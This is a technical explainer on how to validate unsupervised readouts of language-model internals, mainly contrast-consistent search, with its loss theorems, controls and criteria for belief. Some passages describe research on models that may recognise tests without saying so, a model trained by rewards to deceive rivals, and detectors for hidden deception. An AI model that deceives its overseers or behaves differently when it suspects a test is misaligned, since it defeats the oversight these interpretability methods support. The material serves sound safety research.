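# How to validate unsupervised readouts of model internals when no labels exist

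## What a label-free readout is and what can be claimed for it

A readout of model internals is a rule that turns a neural network's internal activity into a statement about what the network represents, for example that it represents a sentence as true or its current input as a likely test. Researchers usually fit such a rule to examples with known answers. They fit a label-free readout to the internal activity alone, under a general requirement such as logical consistency or accurate reconstruction, and interpret the output afterwards.

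These readouts already inform decisions about AI systems. Before Anthropic released its language model Claude Opus 4.6, researchers there used one to look for moments when the model treated a conversation as a test but did not write that it was one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes that audit and concedes that there is no ground truth for such readings, since nobody can observe the model's beliefs. Validating a label-free readout therefore means ruling out other explanations of its output.

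### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of computations called layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "in" contains information about "New" and "Orleans". A small neural network then transforms each vector separately. The model predicts the next word using only the last layer's vector at the last token. It should give "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

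An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Ten tokens in a model with forty layers give four hundred activations, each thousands of numbers long, so anyone building a readout must first choose which to use. At the first layer, the vector holds little more than the identity of its token, and by the last layer it has become a prediction. Anything the model computes along the way must appear in the layers between.

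The simplest readout is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1: $p = \sigma(\theta \cdot h + b)$. Probes fitted with and without labels can both have this form, but they differ in how an optimiser picks $\theta$ and $b$. With labels, it picks values that give high scores to sentences marked true and low scores to sentences marked false. If there are no labels, it minimises a quantity computed from the activations themselves.

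*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) compared a label-free probe with a probe trained on labels, using ten sets of yes-no questions. Averaged over five models, the label-free probe was correct on 71.2 percent of questions, compared with 83.7 percent for the probe trained on labels and 67.2 percent for the models' own calibrated answers. The paper's stated aim was to find what models know, as distinct from what they say. The percentages measure agreement with an answer key, so they are relevant to that aim only to the extent that the models know the answers in the key.

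### Four families of readout

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method of Burns and colleagues, belongs to the first family, which uses contrast pairs. Each pair is the same question completed in two opposite ways, for instance with "Yes" and with "No". CCS fits a probe so that its probabilities for the two completions add up to 1 and are far from 0.5.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn a large dictionary of directions and are trained to reconstruct each activation accurately from only a few of them. A person or another model then names each direction based on the texts in which it is most active. The learned dictionary may not be the only workable one, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Naming a direction well therefore does not show that the model uses it as a unit of computation.

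A third approach translates activations into the model's own vocabulary. The logit lens applies the model's final step to an earlier layer's activation $h$, computing $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h))$, where the matrix $W_U$ normally converts last-layer vectors into a score for every token. This assumes that earlier layers use the same coordinates as the last one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) collects findings that the results are unreliable in early layers and that the method fails entirely on some models. The tuned lens adds a learned translation for each layer, but critics object that it tends to show the model's final answer instead of the intermediate steps.

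The Jacobian Lens, announced in July 2026 in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models*, inserts a matrix $J$ before the final step. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, $J$ records how a small change in the activation shifts the last-layer vectors at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand prompts. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation inclines the model to produce, now or later. The lens works one token at a time, so it has difficulty showing a word such as "photoperiodism", which may be split into several tokens, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

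Verbalizers, the last family, are language models that receive another model's activation and describe it in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a verbalizer on about a million examples to answer questions about activations, such as what instructions a model had received or what words were next to a passage. The training answers come from the source text, so an activation oracle is label-free only for states that its training never covered, such as a secret word that a model hints at but never writes. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. Its verbalizer is trained together with a second model, the reconstructor, which must rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's text.

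### Why the labels are missing

The sentence "Turin is in Spain" would have the label "false" in a dataset because Turin is in Italy. That label doesn't establish whether a given model represents the sentence as false. The model may represent it as true, may not represent it consistently as either true or false, or may be generating text for a character in a world where the facts differ.

Labels based on where a text came from have the same weakness. Researchers often prompt a model to deceive and then label the transcript "deceptive". *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes two cases where such a label may be wrong. In the first, from an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its own posture and gaze.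 The benchmark would count this reply as dishonest, but the model may simply have been writing fiction. In the second, the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. They conclude that the prompt may have changed what the model believes about itself. If so, Gemini was not lying when it said it was Qwen, and it would be wrong to label that statement deceptive.

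Asking the model instead of reading its activations changes those activations, because the question becomes part of the input. Smith and colleagues note that merely asking whether a scenario is realistic makes its artificiality more salient. Asking also relies on honesty, so it fails when the model is maintaining a lie, which is when a readout would be most useful. Economists can use bets to reward people for honest answers, but Herrmann and Levinstein observe that a language model cannot collect the winnings.

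Even a sincere self-report may reflect little of what happens inside the model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input matched the models' predictions. When the target was built from scrambled labels, so that it no longer followed the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell to near the rate of always guessing the most common answer.

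A model's written reasoning can supply some of the missing labels, because we can label a case as deceptive when the model writes out a plan to deceive. But this method mislabels every deception the model doesn't write down as "honest", and catching those cases is the reason for examining the model's internals.

### Four explanations of one score

Suppose a researcher fits a probe without labels, gives the model "Turin is in Spain", gets a score of 0.06, and reports that the model thinks the sentence is false. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, the report would be right if the model tags the sentence as false somewhere in its computation and uses that tag, along with other information, to determine its output. Changing the tag should then change the model's answer to "Is Turin in Spain?", and perhaps also the train route it suggests from Turin to Madrid.

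The tag could also exist without affecting the model's answers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analysed a truth probe for the model Gemma-2-9B. The probe was fitted with labels, but the same problem applies to probes fitted without them. They used an SAE to rank directions in two ways: by how strongly the probe weights them, and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to them. Only 12 of the top 100 directions appeared on both lists. Removing shared directions flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing directions that only the probe favoured flipped 6 percent, although it changed the probe's score much more. Removing random directions flipped 1 percent.

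The contrast is weaker than it looks from these numbers, because the researchers selected the shared directions partly for their influence on the same answer that the test measured. When they ranked directions on one half of the data and tested on the other, the rates were 12.2 and 8.5 percent. Still, a probe's score can change a lot while the model's answers mostly stay the same.

A readout meant to track truth may instead track how likely the text is. "Turin is in Spain" is false, but it is also an unlikely sentence, so a score that tracked likelihood would be low too. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) lists this among the limits of its own truth probes, which may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. A readout can also pick up the opinion of someone in the text. The risk is greater without labels, because nothing in the fitting process favours truth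 over other features. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, concluded that existing unsupervised methods find whatever feature of the activations is most prominent, and they expect later methods to keep confusing a model's knowledge with that of a character it simulates.

Finally, the score may depend more on the probe than on the model. A linear probe adds no factual knowledge of its own, but the way it was fitted affects its score. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Two probes for the true bit, fitted under differently worded instructions, both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same set of rival trials, one reached an AUC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. (The AUC is the chance that a readout scores a random positive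 case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The model and its activations were identical, so the gap must come from the probes.

A verbalizer can add far more knowledge of its own to the answer. It is a language model and may well know where Turin is, so it can call the sentence false even if it recovers only the words from the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that verbalizers often answer from their own knowledge.

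### Choosing a claim before testing it

"The model thinks this is false" can mean several things, and each needs different evidence. A validator has to choose one meaning before running any test. Otherwise any result will support some meaning of the sentence, and the validator will report that one as the finding.

| Claim | What it means for the Turin probe | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | The activations carry enough information to separate true sentences from false ones | The probe does no better than guessing on new sentences |
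| Specific to the named property | The score follows falsehood, whatever the wording, likelihood or speaker | Where falsehood and another property come apart, the score follows the other property |
| Privileged | The score gives information about this model that the sentence alone does not | A predictor that sees only the text does as well |
| Used by the model | The model draws on the state in producing its output | Changing the state alters the output no more than a matched control change does |
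| Calibrated | Of the sentences that score near 0.06, the model holds about 6 percent true | In cases where the state is known, the proportions are different |

Joshi and colleagues insist on separating correlational, interventional and counterfactual claims. Decodability is correlational. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable there, but this doesn't show that the layer computes refusal. Claims that the model uses the decoded information are interventional. If changing the activations changes the refusals, we can say that the change has this effect on the prompts tried. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, for example that the model answered "no" to the Turin question on one occasion because of one particular state. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

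A high score misleads most easily about specificity. In Jayabahu's game, the true bit and the answer that the task prescribes are the same on every ally trial, so a probe fitted only on those trials could be reading either one. For a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals, such a probe scored an AUC of 0.006 on rival trials, while a probe fitted on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations. The first score alone made it look as if the model had hidden the truth. Jayabahu cautions that the second probe also had about twice as many examples and that, since the prompt stated the bit outright, it may have been reading a retained copy of the input.

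The last reservation is about whether the readout gives privileged information, which Li and colleagues define as information one can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not from outside, for example by prompting. An activation depends only on the text and the model's weights, so the practical question is how well someone could predict the readout from the text without access to the activations. For "Turin is in Spain", they would need only an atlas. A truth probe can therefore be shown to give privileged information only on sentences where the model and the atlas differ, which accuracy tests tend to leave out or count as errors.

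A readout's calibration can fail while its other properties hold. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* trained truth probes on plain sentences, then applied them to the same kind of sentence in a chat format. The probes still separated true sentences from false ones, but the scores had shifted as a whole. The paper therefore reports differences between scores rather than absolute values. An AUC would not have revealed the shift, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

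### Conditions for calling the state a belief

Philosophers have also asked what must be true of an internal state for "belief" to be a useful word for it. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, and show that no single condition is sufficient.

Accuracy requires the decoded states to be mostly right on questions the model can be expected to know the answer to. But on any set of settled questions, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online. One earlier probe scored above 80 percent on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its score fell to between 40 and 60 percent.

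Coherence requires a readout's values for related sentences to be logically consistent. A sentence and its negation should get opposite values, a paraphrase should get the same value as the original, and the value for "A and B" should be consistent with the values for A and for B. These conditions can be checked without labels. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but anyone can check that a readout does not affirm both "even" and "odd". However, coherence alone does not show that a readout tracks truth, because many other properties, such as whether most Westerners believe a sentence, are also roughly coherent.

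Uniformity requires the same decoding rule to work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is pragmatic, because a model could track truth with a different code for every topic, but the readout would then be of little help on a new topic. They cite some evidence that the direction for truth differs even between affirmative and negative sentences about cities.

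The last condition, use, requires the model to use the state in a way appropriate to a belief. This is hard to test because the right effect depends on what the model is doing. For example, true beliefs help an honest model inform people and a deceptive model mislead them.

Of the four conditions, accuracy is a demanding form of the table's decodability, coherence and uniformity both bear on specificity, and use appears in both schemes. None of the four requires privileged information. That omission is reasonable in a theory of belief, since a well-informed model should agree with the atlas, but it leaves a gap when validating a readout. A verbalizer that knows geography would look accurate, coherent and uniform even if all it had read from the model was the input.

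Researchers disagree about whether a state must also be capable of being wrong. The philosopher Harding made this a separate criterion in 2023. Herrmann and Levinstein regard it as redundant, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it.

### Evidence tied to the variable

A probe can pass an intervention test without reading what it is supposed to read, because adding any sufficiently large vector to a model's activations will change the output. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes comparing every favourable statistic with a matched control that goes through the same procedure with the identity of the variable removed. Only the excess over that control counts: $\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$, where $\Delta$ is the effect on the output, $I_C$ is the intervention on the claimed variable and $I_0$ is the control.

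Eftekharizadeh tested whether the computation behind a model's explanation drew on a cue that the explanation seldom mentioned. The cue was a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a certain wrong option, and it raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. In the most promising model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that recovered the cue almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.95, and intervening along it moved the model's output more than intervening along a random direction of similar geometry did. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, so most of the apparent sensitivity to the cue came from the fitting and editing procedure.

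Under this standard, it is not enough to show that changing the activation along the Turin probe's direction changes the answer. The change has to be larger than the one produced by a direction fitted the same way but without access to truth. A label-free probe has no labels to scramble, so its control has to be built differently. One candidate is to refit the probe on pairs whose two halves come from different questions, so that they no longer negate each other. Eftekharizadeh also recommends measuring the size of each edit, because directions of equal length can remove very different amounts from an activation. A fourth model did pass the test on one measure, but unequal edits were one reason to doubt that result.

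Under this standard, a readout that passes its control has met a necessary condition for claiming that the model uses the information. If it fails, the result shows only that this intervention, at this layer and on this output, produced no evidence of use. Eftekharizadeh calls this outcome "not established", since the model might still use the same information through an untested route. The table's entry for use therefore refutes a claim about one tested pathway. Concluding that the model doesn't use the information anywhere would require much more evidence.

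## What a low loss shows in contrast-consistent search

Fitting a label-free readout produces a training loss, which measures how far the readout falls short of the requirement set for it. A low loss doesn't necessarily mean that the readout has found the intended state. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a good case for examining this because its loss is simple enough to work out exactly which readouts make it small.

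### How CCS fits a probe

Burns and colleagues start from a list of yes-no questions $q_1, \dots, q_N$ and turn each one into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x_i^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x_i^-$). They run the target model on both texts and record its activation at the last token, which gives two vectors, $\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\phi(x_i^-)$.

These vectors differ for two main reasons. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one text is true and the other false. Only the second difference is of interest, so Burns and colleagues try to remove the first. They compute the average $\mu^+$ of all the "Yes" activations and the average $\mu^-$ of all the "No" activations, and subtract each average from its own half:

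$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

Both halves now have an average of zero and no longer form two separate clusters. Without this step, a probe could give 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No". That probe would meet every requirement of CCS but contain no information about the questions.

An optimiser then fits the linear probe $p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x) + b)$ by minimising the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

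$$L_{\text{cons}} = \left[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{conf}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy it too, so the confidence term adds a penalty unless at least one of the two probabilities is near 0. After training, $p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$ are two estimates of the same thing, and CCS averages them:

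$$\tilde p(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(x_i^+) + (1 - p(x_i^-))\right]$$

A value above 0.5 gives one answer and a value below 0.5 gives the other.

Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss. This produced the average accuracy of 71.2 percent mentioned earlier. The probes' accuracy varied less with the wording of the prompt than that of the models' own calibrated answers, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points between prompts, compared with 6.1. In another test, they put a series of absurd answers before each question. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while that of the probe rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect on the model, so the prefix may simply have confused it, rather than led it to give answers that it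 internally represented as wrong.

### Labels enter through the sign

CCS sorts the questions into two groups but does not determine which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy for both assignments on the test set and reported the higher figure, which requires labels. Farquhar and colleagues call this step truth-disambiguation, and it is still common practice. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) chose the assignment that gave the higher AUC. They also took activations from the layer where CCS worked best on a set of school mathematics problems, so labels influenced the choice of layer too.

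Taking the better of two accuracies means no probe can score below 50 percent. A probe that guesses at random would average about 52 percent on 400 test questions, the usual size in Burns and colleagues' experiments, and about 60 percent on 16. This inflation is small for a large test set, but a bigger problem arises in use, where there is no answer key to determine the sign. The wrong sign would reduce a probe's accuracy from 71 percent to 29 percent.

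Burns and colleagues describe a way, in principle, to find the sign (which group is true) without labels. If statements A and B fall into different groups, exactly one of them is true. "A and B" must then be false and "A or B" must be true, so the group containing "A and B" is the false one. This only works if the model evaluates combined statements correctly. The same test can also expose a probe that tracks something other than truth. If the probe sorts statements by whether they mention an animal, both combinations will mention one and land in the same group, which cannot happen if the groups separate true statements from false ones. But a probe that tracks the opinions of some consistent character would still pass the test.

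### Why every yes-no property reaches zero loss

Burns and colleagues expected CCS to find truth because they thought few other features of a language model would satisfy the same consistency requirement. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the requirement is much weaker than that. Their first theorem concerns any rule $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It states that the probe with

$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

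has a CCS loss of zero, the lowest possible, and that its averaged prediction is $h(q_i)$.

Substituting these values into the formulas proves the result, whatever $h$ means. The consistency term becomes $[h(q_i) - (1 - (1 - h(q_i)))]^2 = [h(q_i) - h(q_i)]^2 = 0$. The confidence term becomes $\min\{h(q_i), 1 - h(q_i)\}^2$, which is also 0 because $h(q_i)$ is either 0 or 1. The averaged prediction is $\tfrac{1}{2}[h(q_i) + (1 - (1 - h(q_i)))] = h(q_i)$.

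The table uses four questions to show how this works. Each probe has two outputs per question, the first for the text ending in "Yes" and the second for the text ending in "No".

| Question | Correct answer | Mentions an animal | Truth probe | Animal probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are sharks mammals? | No | Yes | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Turin in Italy? | Yes | No | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
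| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In every row, each probe outputs one 1 and one 0. The two outputs add up to 1 and the smaller is 0, so both probes have a loss of exactly zero. The animal probe gets two of the four answers right, which is no better than guessing. Someone who saw only the losses could not tell which probe was which.

The loss does exclude a probe that only detects animals. Such a probe would give 1 to both "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", so the consistency term would be 1. The animal probe in the table avoids this by giving 1 when the text mentions an animal and ends in "Yes", or mentions no animal and ends in "No". This combination is called an exclusive or (XOR). Truth has the same form here, since a text is true when the correct answer and the ending match. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* points out that the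 designers of CCS thought of truth as a basic feature, but contrast pairs turn it into an XOR.

Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns the reply that perhaps only a few features inside a model are consistent under negation, in which case a researcher could list them all and pick out the model's knowledge. They disagree, because language models represent a great many features. For example, representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs is consistent under negation. Their own experiments found linear CCS probes following features other than truth.

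Some later work still interprets the probe's output as a belief. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) describes $p(x)$ as the model's internal estimate of whether a proposition is true. That may be correct for a particular probe, but the evidence has to come from something other than the loss.

### Imperfect probes have equally good rivals

The first theorem covers only probes that output exactly 0 or 1. A real probe never does, because the function $\sigma$ only approaches those values. The second theorem of Farquhar and colleagues shows that for any probe $p$ and any labelling $g$ of the questions, there is another probe with the same loss whose answers are exactly $g$. There is therefore no general guarantee that a probe whose answers are true will have a lower loss than other probes.

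To construct it, we leave both probabilities unchanged on each question where the answer of $p$ already agrees with $g$. Where it disagrees, we replace both probabilities with 1 minus themselves, which reverses the answer. If the two probabilities were $a$ and $c$, the consistency term was $(a + c - 1)^2$, and it is now $(1 - a + 1 - c - 1)^2 = (1 - a - c)^2$, which is the same number.

The confidence term first needs a small correction, because the original version rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues replace it with $\min\{a, c, 1-a, 1-c\}^2$, where $a$ and $c$ are the two outputs. Reversing the answers, by subtracting each output from 1, only reorders the four numbers, so the minimum stays the same. For example, the outputs 0.9 and 0.2 have a consistency loss of 0.01 and a corrected confidence loss of 0.01, and so do the reversed outputs, 0.1 and 0.8.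 Under the original formula, the reversal would have changed the confidence loss from 0.04 to 0.01, for a reason unrelated to truth.

### Whether a linear probe can express the rivals

These theorems show that rival probes exist as functions but, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, not that a linear probe can compute them. If the animal property is plotted on one axis and the ending on the other, the four combinations form the corners of a square. The animal probe has to separate one diagonal pair of corners from the other, which no straight line can do. So if the activations contained only those two properties, each along its own direction, a linear probe could not produce the animal labelling.

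With few enough questions, a linear probe can produce almost any labelling, whatever the activations represent. Suppose there are $N$ pairs and each activation has more than $2N$ numbers. Subtracting the averages makes the $x_i^+$ activations add up to zero, and likewise the $x_i^-$ activations. Assume there are no other linear relations among the $2N$ activations, and write $u_i = \theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x_i^+)$ and $v_i = \theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$. The $u_i$ must add up to zero, and so must the $v_i$, but they can otherwise take any values, because finding a suitable $\theta$ means solving $2N - 2$ independent linear equations with more than $2N$ unknowns, which is always possible.

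Choose any labelling that gives 1 to $n_1$ questions and 0 to the other $n_0$, with at least one of each. Set $b = 0$ and pick a large number $K$. Let $u_i = K n_0$ for the questions labelled 1 and $u_i = -K n_1$ for those labelled 0, and let $v_i = -u_i$ for every question. The $u_i$ add up to $n_1 K n_0 - n_0 K n_1 = 0$, as required, and so do the $v_i$. Because $\sigma(-u) = 1 - \sigma(u)$, the two probabilities in each pair add up to exactly 1. As $K$ grows, they approach 0 and 1, and the loss approaches zero.

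The only exceptions are the two labellings that put every question in the same class. Labelling every question "yes" would require a positive total $u_i + b$ for every "Yes" text and a negative total $v_i + b$ for every "No" text. But the average total in each half is $b$, which cannot be both positive and negative. The normalisation step therefore excludes only two of the $2^N$ labellings. With the 600 training questions that Burns and colleagues took from most of their datasets, about $4 \times 10^{180}$ labellings remain.

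For activations with 4,096 numbers, the argument applies to 600 pairs, which give 1,200 activations. It does not apply to the main runs of Burns and colleagues, which combined about nine prompts per dataset and so had roughly 10,800 activations. With that many, a linear probe can follow a rival property only if the model's activations happen to encode it linearly. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* discusses whether models may make many XORs linearly readable by accident or as a by-product of other computations. If they do, a probe could follow many rival properties even with large datasets.

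The same algebra shows why unbalanced data is a problem. In a perfectly consistent probe, $b$ must be 0, so the positive and negative values of $u_i$ must cancel. If 99 percent of the correct answers are "yes", the values for the remaining 1 percent must be 99 times as large on average, which probably steers the optimiser towards properties that split the questions more evenly. If all the answers are "yes", a probe cannot achieve a low loss by following the answer. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on computer scripts of which 50, 99 or 100 percent were safe, because malicious examples are rare in practice. They also tried data with prominent distractions and data with unanswerable questions. None of their methods, including CCS, did reliably well on any of the three problems.

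### What held-out pairs rule out

A validator can rule out memorised labellings without using any labels by computing the loss on held-out pairs. There is no reason to expect a probe that has memorised an arbitrary labelling to give consistent and confident outputs on new questions. For comparison, a probe that ignores its input does best by always outputting 0.4, which gives a loss of $0.2^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.20$ per pair. If the loss is almost zero in training but around 0.20 or higher on held-out pairs, the probe has learned nothing general.

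A low loss on new pairs shows that the probe follows some property that the model represents in the same way across questions. That property could be truth, whether most people would answer yes, or, if the activations contain it in the required form, whether the text mentions an animal. All of these apply just as well to new questions as to old ones.

Testing on a different dataset can rule out some of the properties a probe might be tracking. Burns and colleagues trained probes on Amazon product reviews and tested them on the other datasets, where they averaged 71.8 percent accuracy, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Those probes therefore probably didn't rely on a quirk of the reviews. But a probe that tracked a property found in every dataset, such as the answer a typical writer would give, would also transfer.

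In the same paper, CCS often did well with very few training pairs, sometimes only one, though the results varied a lot between datasets. By the argument above, eight pairs allow 254 different labellings with almost no loss. If the optimiser still tends to find the accurate labelling, the loss cannot be the reason, and something else must make the direction that produces it easier to reach than the others.

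### What the two loss terms do

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) traced this preference to the confidence term. They trained CCS probes on the language model Llama-2-7B and then removed the loss terms one at a time. The table gives the average accuracy (%) over 30 random starts for the five datasets where CCS worked well.

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
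|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Cities and countries | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

Consistency was supposed to distinguish truth from other features, yet removing the consistency term made little difference on four of the five datasets. Removing the confidence term ruined the probes. That term was originally meant to prevent the solution in which every output is 0.5. Schouten and Bloem blocked this solution in other ways, by fixing the length of $\theta$ and by excluding directions in which the training activations do not vary. Accuracy with consistency alone was still only between 58 and 77 percent, so the confidence term must have a further effect.

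They explain it geometrically. An output near 0 or 1 requires a large value of $\theta \cdot \tilde\phi(x)$. If the length of $\theta$ is fixed, the way to get large values is to point $\theta$ in a direction along which the activations vary a lot. The direction of greatest variation is called the first principal component. On the film reviews, probes trained with consistency alone had almost nothing in common with the leading principal components. Adding the confidence term moved them closer, and probes trained with confidence alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first component. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

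This makes concrete the claim by Farquhar and colleagues that CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent. Writing a question with two opposite endings tends to make the contrasted property one of the main sources of variation, so the bias toward prominent features often helps, but it leads the probe away from truth when something else varies more.

The preference for prominent features also affects methods other than CCS. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that a model can easily predict from one another. The researchers gave it pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. This rule is consistent but unrelated to what a model has learned about good poems, and the algorithm did no better than guessing.

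### Relative consistency and the eigenvalue test

Schouten and Bloem propose relative contrast consistency, which measures how closely the two halves of each pair cancel out relative to how much the activations vary along a direction. The comparison with variation is needed because, along a direction in which activations hardly vary, both halves of every pair are close to zero. Both probabilities are then close to 0.5 and add up to about 1 automatically, so their agreement is uninformative.

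It can be computed exactly, with no random starting point. Put the normalised "Yes" activations in the rows of a matrix $X_+$ and the "No" activations in the rows of $X_-$. Take the variation of the differences within pairs, subtract the variation of the activations themselves, and look for the directions $v$ where the result is largest. Most of the terms cancel, leaving an eigenvalue problem:

$$-\left(X_+^\top X_- + X_-^\top X_+\right) v = \nu v$$

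The solutions are perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue $\nu$. For an eigenvector $v$ of length 1, $\nu = -2\sum_i (v \cdot \tilde\phi(x_i^+))(v \cdot \tilde\phi(x_i^-))$. The eigenvalue is large and positive when the two halves of each pair lie far from zero on opposite sides along $v$. The first eigenvector was almost exactly as accurate as CCS where CCS gave the same result from every starting point. Where CCS results varied between starting points, the eigenvector's accuracy fell between those of the best and worst runs.

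The full list of eigenvalues is more useful for validation than the first direction alone, because it indicates how many properties the contrast pairs vary at once. For the Amazon reviews, the first eigenvalue was clearly larger than the rest, as it should be if the pairs isolate one property. For COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, two eigenvalues stood out. One COPA item says that a host served dinner to his guests and asks whether it is more likely that the guests were gracious or that they went hungry. Schouten and Bloem read the items with the most extreme values on the first direction and found that it separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones. The first direction predicted the correct answer only 53 percent of the time, while the second reached 70 percent, slightly more than the best of the 30 CCS runs.

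A researcher without labels could have seen from the two large eigenvalues that something was wrong with COPA. They would have had to read examples to work out what the directions meant, and they would have needed an answer key to recognise the second as truth. A single large eigenvalue can also mislead. If every correct answer in a dataset were pleasant and every wrong one unpleasant, truth and pleasantness would together produce only one large eigenvalue.

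Schouten and Bloem also tried dividing the variation of the sums within pairs by the variation of the activations, instead of subtracting one from the other. The ratio is 0 when the halves cancel perfectly and 2 when they are identical. This removes the advantage of high-variance directions. But when there are more dimensions than activations, the counting argument applies again, so many directions have a ratio of exactly 0 and the list of ratios provides little information about the dataset. Both versions also assume that an activation would have to move along the direction separating the two halves to change sides.

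### The assumptions behind any unsupervised method

Researchers had met a similar problem before CCS existed. A picture of a toy might depend on a few independent factors, such as position, size and colour. A "disentangled" representation has a separate coordinate for each factor, and many researchers hoped to learn one from unlabelled pictures. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that learning one this way is impossible without assumptions about both the learning method and the data.

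Two independent, normally distributed factors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each with mean 0 and variance 1, show why. Their mixtures $z_1' = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $z_2' = (z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ are also independent and normally distributed, and they contain the same information. A world that generates pictures from $z_1$ and $z_2$ can produce the same pictures, with the same frequencies, as one that generates them from $z_1'$ and $z_2'$. Yet a representation that separates the factors of one world mixes those of the other. The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density, and it shows that there are infinitely many such mixtures. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the problem remains even with unlimited data.

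Farquhar and colleagues describe their result as analogous to the theorem of Locatello and colleagues. Mixing the factors leaves the distribution of pictures unchanged, just as reversing the answers to some questions leaves the CCS loss unchanged. Neither theorem implies that a method must fail on real data, because real data have structure and a method may happen to favour the right solution. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets to test this in practice. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

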